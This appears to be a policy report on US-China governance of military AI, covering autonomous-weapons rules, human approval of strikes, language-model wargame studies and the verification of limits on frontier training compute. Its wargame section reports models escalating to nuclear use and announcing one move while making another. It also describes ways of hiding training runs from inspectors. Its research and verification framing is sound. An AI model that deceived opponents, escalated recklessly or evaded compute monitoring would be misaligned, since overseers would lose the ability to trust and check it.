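The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't ban such weapons or require a "human in the loop", usually meaning a person who approves each attack, though many people assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained this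 before the revision.

Designers must instead let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision kept that aim, according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website, which quotes an official calling the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them. Cyber weapons and some supervised defences against incoming missiles are exempt.

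The word "appropriate" lets the standard vary with the weapon. A gun that protects a ship from missiles has seconds to fire, so human judgment may mean deciding to switch it on. For a strike on a city building, it may mean an officer studying the building for hours. That flexibility makes military sense, but an outsider will find it very hard to say that a given weapon breaks the rule.

Under the directive, whether the jammed drone could attack would depend on how the Pentagon had classified it. A semi-autonomous drone may attack only targets an operator has chosen, and its designers must prevent it from picking a new one if the link fails. If senior officials had approved the drone as an autonomous weapon, it could hit the tank.

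These rules may already have changed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline had passed by the end of September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". A weapon could meet that definition without a person approving any of its strikes.

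The memorandum also weakens a check from outside the armed forces. Commanders remain accountable for how they use AI, but agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz connect this provision with the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons.

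A targeting manual that the Pentagon revised without announcement in April 2026 is the clearest sign of where American practice may go. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the manual says that humans currently initiate actions, but it describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also raises the possibility that the speed of war will require "completely autonomous systems". The manual warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

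The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Both accounts can be true, since the manual's new chapter is about the future. But a force that expects AI to initiate actions would have trouble keeping a promise to involve people in every military decision, though it could easily keep a promise to involve them in decisions to launch major operations.

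Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants many more uncrewed weapons. On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, that would build and supply robotic systems for all the services, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and have the command begin work by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorize a new command of this type, but if it does not act, Hegseth could delegate some of his existing powers to the command.

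The name overstates how much will be autonomous, because people steer many military drones remotely. But the command's mission is to build cheap systems in large quantities, and an army flying thousands of drones may not have enough trained operators, or radio links that survive jamming. Either shortage would be a reason to let the drones do more by themselves.

Developers may not follow the Pentagon's existing guidance closely. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).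 The office that helps to teach these principles had filled three of its ten posts. The survey suggests that a written American policy is weak evidence of what a particular system will do, though the sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the findings don't prove that any weapon is out of control.

If the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements for a weapon, it must by law tell the defence committees in Congress within 30 days and explain why, for what system and for how long, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If those rules became law, a defence secretary would need Congress to change them, whereas he can rewrite a directive alone.

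### Chinese rules

China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. The best guide to its official position is a pair of papers that it submitted in 2018 and 2022 to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In the 2022 paper, China divides these weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It gives the unacceptable kind five characteristics:

- The weapon carries enough explosive or other payload to kill.
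- No person intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of the conditions, the setting or the target.
- It learns by itself and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

On the natural reading, China considers a weapon unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. Hardly any commander would want a weapon that he could neither aim nor stop, so a ban on such weapons would barely restrict the Chinese armed forces. China would accept highly autonomous weapons, provided they comply with the laws of war and people can suspend them at any time.

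Nobody can suspend the jammed drone while its link is down, so it does not clearly qualify as acceptable. But it isn't unacceptable either, because it attacks only tanks and learns nothing new. China could therefore support a treaty based on its own definition and still deploy the drone.

Chinese military writers have been more open about what they hope to gain from AI. They expect "intelligentised" warfare, in which the side that understands the battlefield and gives orders faster has the advantage. Chen Hanghui, a Chinese army scholar cited in Elsa Kania's 2017 study *Battlefield Singularity*, argues that machines may eventually make combat too fast for human thought. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than an adversary.

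China's military also has its own reason to want advice from AI. It has not fought a major war since 1979, and the Chinese military press complains that some officers cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions. Software that proposes plans could make up for some of that inexperience, but inexperienced officers are also the least able to recognize a bad plan.

Other Chinese specialists are more cautious. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI and found many worries about unreliable data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. These articles show what officers and engineers are debating, but commanders' actual orders may differ considerably.

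The Communist Party controls the armed forces so tightly that senior officers cannot answer a hotline without instructions, so it is unlikely to let a machine start a major operation. But leaders who distrust their junior officers may want to use software for smaller decisions, because headquarters can set the software's rules in advance.

### How the two countries have voted and signed

Neither government has been willing to accept detailed international rules on military AI, and the United States has become less willing since Trump returned to office.

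| Forum | What governments were asked to support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit in The Hague, February 2023 | A general call for responsible military use of AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political declaration, 2023 | American-drafted principles for military AI and autonomy | Launched it | Did not join |
| UN General Assembly, December 2023 | A resolution to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons | In favour | Abstained |
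| Summit in Seoul, September 2024 | A "blueprint" that included human control over nuclear weapons | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | A resolution to continue work towards rules on autonomous weapons | Against | Abstained |
| Summit in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Twenty principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons | Did not sign | Did not sign |

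The 2023 resolution passed by 152 votes to four, with 11 abstentions, and the 2025 resolution by 164 to six, with seven abstentions. Most governments evidently want rules, but their votes cannot bind the two countries with the most advanced military AI. In Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the principles, according to Reuters, even though these were not legally binding. The principles encouraged clear chains of command, thorough testing and some sharing of information about national oversight.

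China could reasonably say that its position has hardly changed, while the United States went from promoting such texts to opposing them. China has also lost little by abstaining, since other countries blocked the rules.

The United States has objected in particular to human control of individual strikes. During UN negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2026, American and Russian delegates got several safeguards removed from a draft, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report. One safeguard would have required a person to verify AI-identified targets before a strike, and others would have required systems to operate "predictably" and "reliably".

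This makes Bessent's broadest statement hard to take literally. At the United Nations, the administration had opposed human verification of targets, so it is unlikely to have promised China human involvement in "any military decisions" a few weeks later. His statement about major operations fits American policy much better.

The meeting between Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November did not settle the question. They issued what Global Times calls the China-Russia-US Heads of State Declaration Toward Peace, whose four points cover the United Nations, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risk. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reported that the leaders had also pledged closer cooperation on AI. But the text that the Romanian news site Gândul published in *Summitul istoric SUA–Rusia–China s-a încheiat cu o declarație comună în patru puncte* (2026)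 does not mention AI.

The declaration's line that nobody can win a nuclear war repeats one that the three governments affirmed with Britain and France in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). Seven weeks later, Russia invaded Ukraine, and Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert within days. Affirming the line did not stop Russia from making nuclear threats.

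The new part of the declaration promises three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but sets no date or format. A Chinese expert quoted by Global Times said that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic at this stage, because China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. That objection to limits on warheads applies much less to a discussion of how AI might corrupt a missile warning, since a corrupted warning could hurt a country with a small arsenal as badly as one with a large arsenal.

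### When a person approves but does not control

An officer who has to approve 60 targets in an hour has one minute for each. That may be enough to see that a vehicle is a truck, but not to find out who is in it. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military disputed this and said that its analysts examine targets independently. If the magazine's sources were right, a person approved every strike, but with little information beyond the system's output.

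Officers may also trust a machine too much. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system wrongly classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew thought they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down an American fighter and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews had been trained to trust the software.

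Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in 2024 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were ordinary adults with no lives at stake, so soldiers might behave differently. Still, a short course on AI could leave an officer in the group most likely to trust it too much.

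A high approval rate can be a sign that officers are missing an AI system's mistakes. Suppose the system recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If the officers reject only 20, they have approved at least 80 wrong ones. Either military could test for this by planting false targets in training and counting how many its officers reject.

People can overrule a machine when they have other information and time to use it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. If one AI system had combined every source into a single confident answer, he would have had much less information to check it against.

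### AI models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test what language models might advise in a crisis. In one of the first such studies, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had AI models run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. On each turn, the models could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three situations: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

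All five models sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up their forces. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which no sensible government would deploy in that form. But the other models escalated even from the calm start.

That experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a wargame about a fictional US-China crisis, then gave the same game to language models that simulated teams of players. The models and the people broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their behaviour shifted with changes in the scenario. Telling a model that its players were strict pacifists made little difference, which is a problem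 for using simulated teams to predict what real leaders would do.

The models in these studies are now old. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models could announce one move and make another. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's main demands. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

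The 95% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Payne ran only 21 games, and he built them around nuclear confrontation, with nuclear strikes among the options. A model that treats the exercise as a game may take risks it would advise a real president against. None of the three experiments tested a military's own system or had a model advise a human who could refuse. Developers have since released stronger models, which may behave better or worse.

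The models' advice was unstable in ways that matter for human control. Their choices changed when the scenario changed or a deadline was added, and a commander would not know in advance which details would change the advice. Under time pressure, the commander would also have the least chance to question it. Liao told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or widen a war. American and Chinese experts could develop such scenarios together without revealing any weapon.

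### What one side could check about the other

The two militaries could begin by exchanging written rules. The Pentagon could use the 2014 notification memorandum to send Beijing the updated Directive 3000.09. It could even share the targeting manual, which is unclassified but unreleased. China would have to write comparable rules for foreign readers. Each side could then ask the other to explain terms such as "appropriate" or "suspend", and a later change to the rules would be a warning. The documents would not prove what either side does in combat.

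Exercises would reveal more, because observers invited under the same memorandum could watch whether officers question an AI system's advice and how much time they have to do so. But the hosts could stage the exercise for the observers' benefit. They would also be reluctant to let a rival see how often their officers miss planted errors, so they might share no more than the test method.

Nuclear launch procedures are more secret, but checking them matters less because each leader would probably keep the launch decision for himself whatever the other side did. The same is mostly true of the decision to start a major operation.

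For individual strikes, by contrast, both militaries have reasons to let machines act faster, and neither could see whether the other was keeping a promise not to. New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile because warheads are physical objects. But a rule that a person must approve each strike exists partly in software, and the same drone could carry one program that waits for approval and another that does not. An inspector would have to examine the code on every drone and then make sure nobody changed it afterward. Neither military would allow this, since the code would show an enemy how to defeat the weapon.

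Battlefield evidence would not settle whether a human controlled a weapon either. A drone that sends and receives no radio signals might be attacking by itself, or its operator might be steering it through a long fibre-optic cable, as both Russia and Ukraine do in their war. Engineers examining the wreckage could find that a drone could choose its own targets, but not necessarily whether it had done so.

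It would be more practical to hold each government responsible for how its machines behave around the other's forces. The two governments could explicitly apply the 2014 and 2015 rules on air and sea encounters to uncrewed ships and aircraft, and agree that whoever deploys a drone is as responsible for it as if a pilot had been on board. The other side could then record how close the drone came and how it manoeuvred without needing to know whether a person or a program was steering.

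## Could stronger limits on frontier models be checked?

Bessent wants American and Chinese evaluators to compare how they test advanced models before release, which would not restrict what either country builds. A cap on training would restrict both countries, but neither government is likely to respect one without evidence that the other is doing the same. Researchers can describe convincing checks on the largest training runs. They are much weaker for smaller runs, which are becoming more useful as methods improve.

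### Exchanging test methods

The Carnegie Endowment argued in July that the dialogue's most valuable results could include sharing methods for testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade control.

CAISI, the American government's model-testing centre, is the obvious US participant, but China divides the work among several bodies. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public may need a security assessment before launch, and that regulators can inspect their training data and algorithms. The standards committee TC260 publishes a non-binding safety framework that covers models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves. In 2025 Chinese universities and institutes formed the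 China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. CAISI might have to ask a regulator about legal requirements, TC260 about standards and an institute about how a test works.

Chinese evaluators would probably learn more from an exchange of test results than American evaluators would. CAISI can already download the weights of many leading Chinese models and test them without permission. Chinese evaluators cannot do the same with closed American models, which Chinese researchers reach through overseas proxies, according to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026).

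In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) describe four risks of such cooperation. It could make everyone's models more capable, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets or let the rival plant a hidden flaw. They judge that verification research and writing shared protocols carry less of this risk than shared infrastructure and joint evaluations. Bessent's proposal therefore falls partly among the riskier kinds of cooperation.

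Evaluations are sensitive because testers have to draw out a model's best performance to learn how dangerous it could be, and the techniques they use can also improve the model. Telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. A test of hacking or weapons knowledge can also reveal what the testers know about those subjects. Even a score alone can help a developer who wants a dangerous capability, by showing whether the latest version is closer to it.

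Evaluators can still share much of their method without revealing the sensitive parts. In the British and American test, for example, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps. To interpret that figure, a Chinese evaluator would need to know how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and whether anyone was defending the network. CAISI could share all of this and still withhold the prompts that worked best and any unpatched software flaws.

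The two sides could discuss some subjects even more safely, such as how to keep test questions out of training data, how to define an AI incident and how to test the systems that monitor agents. The British institute has already published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so using it together would reveal nothing new. Bucknall and colleagues also note that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of the locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Those locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. AI test methods are often harder to explain without revealing the knowledge behind them.

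### Finding the chips

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors checking a limit on training have to confirm that the computing a country declares is what it claims to be, and that the country is not doing more in secret. The table lists the main methods.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
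| Chip inventories | Who owns how many chips | Smuggled chips, and where the others are | Well for owners, poorly for locations |
| Satellite images | Large data centres, from their cooling equipment | Small sites, and what any site is computing | Yes, for sites above about 10 megawatts |
| Electricity records | Large loads that run day and night | Whether the load is AI or a smelter | Yes, if the power company cooperates |
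| Inspection of data centres | Chips that someone adds, removes or alters | Sites that nobody declared | Partly; monitored entrances would take under two years |
| Re-running declared work | False claims about a training run | Work that nobody declared | Only in research so far |
| Sensors and security features on chips | Activity that doesn't match the declaration | Determined evasion, for now | Not reliably |
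| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites and false records | Small, loyal teams | Yes, but nobody knows how well |

Inventories are promising because few companies can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could follow new chips from these factories to a registered data centre. They would also need Beijing to grant access to the factories that make China's own AI chips.

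Chips already in use are a bigger problem. In an Epoch AI count cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They could attribute some of the rest to China or to smaller owners, but perhaps a million remained unaccounted for. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are, and the researchers had found the buildings housing only 15% of the total, although they looked only for large sites.

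Satellites can help find data centres. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs rows of cooling towers, which stand out beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one study, software searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below. A site with 1,000 chips is harder to spot because it can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt detection limit comes from a single public study, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

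Electricity records have the same problem. Unlike offices, data centres use power at a nearly constant rate day and night, but so do paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. Some American cryptocurrency sites draw up to 500 megawatts. The records can identify suspicious sites, but someone then has to visit them.

### One large training run

Suppose two governments ban any training run above 10²⁷ operations, nearly 50 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 79,000 years to reach that limit. To reach it in 100 days, a developer would need about 290,000 of these chips, which would draw roughly 290 megawatts. If the chips were comparable to the 1.12 million that Epoch attributes to China, they would equal about a quarter of that total.

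A run of that size would be hard to hide, though a developer could make it easier by using fewer chips for longer. With 100,000 chips, the same run takes 290 days. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with that many chips would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out that a determined state could do it. With 10,000 chips, the run takes almost eight years, by which time the model would have little value.

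Lower ceilings on training compute are much harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with a numerical ceiling. Two would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations, one above 10²⁵ and one above 10²⁴. GPT-4, released in 2023, would have exceeded the two lower ceilings.

| Operations in the run | Chips needed for 100 days | Approximate power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
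| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 megawatts | A very large data centre |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 megawatts | A large building with cooling towers |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 megawatts | Cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 megawatts | Three shipping containers |

Better algorithms move developers down this table by reducing the computing they need. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁷ operations would take about 3.7 × 10²⁵, which 10,700 chips could perform in 100 days. A site with that many chips is close to the smallest that satellites can find reliably. The governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling to cover the same dangers, and each reduction would apply it to more companies and to buildings that are harder to spot.

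Developers could also split the run across many sites. Thirty sites with fewer than 10,000 chips each would all fall below 10 megawatts, and together they could still reach 10²⁷ operations in about 100 days if the links between them caused no delay. In practice, the links would slow training because the chips have to keep exchanging results. But researchers are developing methods that need less communication, which makes scattered training more practical.

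The later stages of training are even easier to hide. After the main run, developers train a model further, for example by rewarding it for correct answers to hard problems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would limit this stage to 10²³ operations, which 29 chips could perform in 100 days. Much of this training consists of the model writing answers, so from outside it may look like ordinary customer use.

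A ceiling of 10²⁷ operations could be checked today, in the sense that anyone breaking it quickly would need an enormous, visible building. The ceiling would do much less to stop someone from making an existing model more dangerous.

### Checking a declared data centre

Once a country has declared a data centre, inspectors could check that its chips stay there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes that both sides monitor the entrances and install cameras that watch the chips. It rates monitored entrances as highly feasible, with less than two years of preparation, and cites similar arrangements under START, the 1991 nuclear treaty. These measures would show whether anyone had moved the chips, but not whether the chips were running a forbidden program.

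Inspectors could check the training program by re-running parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training and give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, which would reveal any later change to the copies. The inspectors would pick a few intervals at random, repeat the training with the declared data and see whether they get the next copy. If a developer had faked 5% of the intervals, 60 random checks would catch at least one fake about 95% of the time. Inspectors might therefore need to repeat only a small part of a long run.

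This check needs a computer that both sides trust and a way to allow for the small differences that arise when chips repeat the same calculation. It also would not detect a second program running on the same machines. Power meters could in principle reveal one, because extra work usually takes extra energy.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements of Nvidia's older A100 chips to calculate how well power records could reveal hidden computing. In the worst case, a power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machines' declared capacity. An operator who deliberately matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions, the figure fell to 5.9% at best.

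If the same percentage held for a data centre that could perform 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, its owner could still hide 5.9 × 10²⁵ of them, nearly three times the estimate for training GPT-4. Inspectors would need another source of evidence, such as the traffic between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting a recorder on the connection between the data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors would not have to trust every processor inside.

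Whistleblowers could expose a secret training run without any new equipment. Suppose 200 people know about the run, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. There is an 87% chance that at least one will, but with only 20 people it drops to 18%, so small runs are again the hardest to catch. A Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreigners would also take a grave risk, so the real chance per person could be far below 1%. Baker and colleagues consider ways to protect informants from their own governments, though Beijing and Washington seem unlikely to welcome such a scheme.

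### How long would a verified limit take, and how long could it last?

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think states could eventually build six largely separate layers of verification. Three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, and need relatively little preparation. The other three use features built into AI chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The group expects that cheats could get around all three of these until researchers make substantial progress, but doesn't estimate when that will happen.

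MIRI's draft uses strict rules to make up for weak verification technology. Countries would accept continuous inspection of declared chips, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors couldn't identify. That would work even with today's instruments, but the economic cost would be very high, since some of those chips would be doing harmless and profitable work. The draft would also require monitoring of clusters with more than 16 H100 chips, so it would reach well beyond the leading laboratories.

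Koopmanschap and Barten think inspection backed by a shutdown is technically sufficient for the chips that inspectors know about. They expect enforcement to cost more as the ceiling falls, because more organisations will be able to break it. But they leave out the parts that are probably hardest for Washington and Beijing: legal and commercial obstacles, how each would check the other's domestic enforcement, and what either would do about a violation.

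A pause would also become harder to sustain over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that agree to stop frontier development, though each could secretly continue. If the world's stock of computing power keeps growing during the pause, a secret project can reach the old frontier faster, which leaves the honest side less time to respond. In one worked example, both countries have good reason to cooperate until month 18.9. Shared safety research that each can verify extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

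Those months depend on the example's assumptions, so they are not a sound basis for planning a treaty. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a pause would last longer if it also limited the production of new chips. MIRI's draft includes such a limit, which would make an agreement much harder to negotiate.

Some of the preparation could begin without an agreed limit on models. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could turn broad goals into claims that inspectors can check, and how they might develop the tools together. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent in 1988 by measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later, their governments ratified a limit on the size of tests that they had signed in 1974. For AI, each side might try to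 detect a forbidden program on a small test cluster that the other had set up, with no valuable model on it.

### Secrets, open weights and private companies

Verification could expose what both countries most want to protect. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an inspector inside a data centre might learn what hardware it contains and where its security is weak. Washington, which already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, would be especially reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors to a building that stores those models' weights.

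The usual reply is to restrict what inspectors can see. The Open Skies Treaty, which the United States and Russia have both left, let countries fly over each other's territory with cameras limited to an agreed resolution. A sealed device in a data centre could similarly report only whether the work there matched what had been declared. Each side would worry that the other had hidden a back door in the device, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and rewarding people who find flaws. But that would also help anyone looking for a way round it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that verification research in general carries the same danger.

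Open-weight models are a harder problem. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can train it further on a few dozen chips, and no inspector can recall the copies. A ceiling on training would still limit the capability of the next published model. A rule about publication would do more, and both governments have ways to enforce one. MacCarthy wrote in mid-July that American officials were using export controls to decide which models companies could release, and that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. Later that month, Moonshot still planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.

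Private companies own most of the data centres and would have to let inspectors in. The accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September does not require them to do so. It commits them to nothing, because it says only that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt certain controls. A former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that a useful agreement has to be effective, verifiable and enforceable.

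Governments can compel companies if they choose to, so this obstacle is more a matter of will than of principle. Amodei of Anthropic has proposed placing outside evaluators in AI laboratories with the same access as employees. The evaluators could also confirm how much computing power a training run had used. But according to The Indian Express interview, his proposal is not American law, and Chinese rules also give outside evaluators no continuing role during development.

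### Has either government accepted a limit?

Neither government is known to have accepted a ceiling on training, a pause or any other limit on how capable its models may become. After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent said that "we must stay ahead" in the race with China.

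Vice President JD Vance came closer to the problem that verification is supposed to solve. Asked about a pause, he said he didn't know, and wondered, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" Good monitoring could show whether China had paused, but it would not persuade an official who wants the lead for its own sake. Beijing objects to measures that might stop it from catching up, and a ceiling that froze the American advantage would be such a measure. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* for practical cooperation alongside competition, a much smaller request than a ceiling.

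The demand for a limit comes mostly from outside the two governments. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the talks to slow AI development enough for methods of controlling AI to catch up: "what's needed is not semiconductors, energy, or capital, but rather time". According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Many American voters might agree. In an October poll cited in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast.

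## Can the talks survive chip controls, Taiwan and changes of leadership?

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety. The talks may face harder tests in January, when a new Congress takes office and the trade truce expires.

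### What the chip rule does

American rules already barred exports of the most powerful chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent time on those chips in data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it has reason to know the site will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power.

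Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which adds up the ratings of all the chips involved. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 760 of them would take more than two years to perform the computation used to train GPT-4. The threshold is therefore far below what frontier training requires, and it also covers large services that only run trained models.

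The threshold applies to linked data centres as a group, so companies can't avoid it by spreading work over several buildings. Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence for most shipments of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Washington suspects middlemen divert chips to China.

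ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of the computing power suitable for training frontier models. The six months in its title refer to a delay in computing power. The delay in ability would probably be shorter, since Chinese developers can learn from existing models. The delay also depends heavily on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, each ten percentage points of rented computing power that the rule actually blocks adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay would require blocking more than half of the rented computing power.

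Chinese companies expect the rule to affect them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay training of the company's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

But Washington has kept a lot of discretion over how it applies the rule. The Commerce Department will judge licence applications case by case and has not published its criteria. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as software that picks the next video for a viewer. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is probably the main customer at two of the largest Malaysian sites, so a generous reading would matter. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, warned that this could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". Washington could soften the rule as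 a favour to Beijing through individual licences, and outsiders might not notice.

### How China responded

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" on 17 November and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The same day, the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced the rule (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). Two days later, Xi told Trump that they should manage differences they could not yet resolve and prevent escalation.

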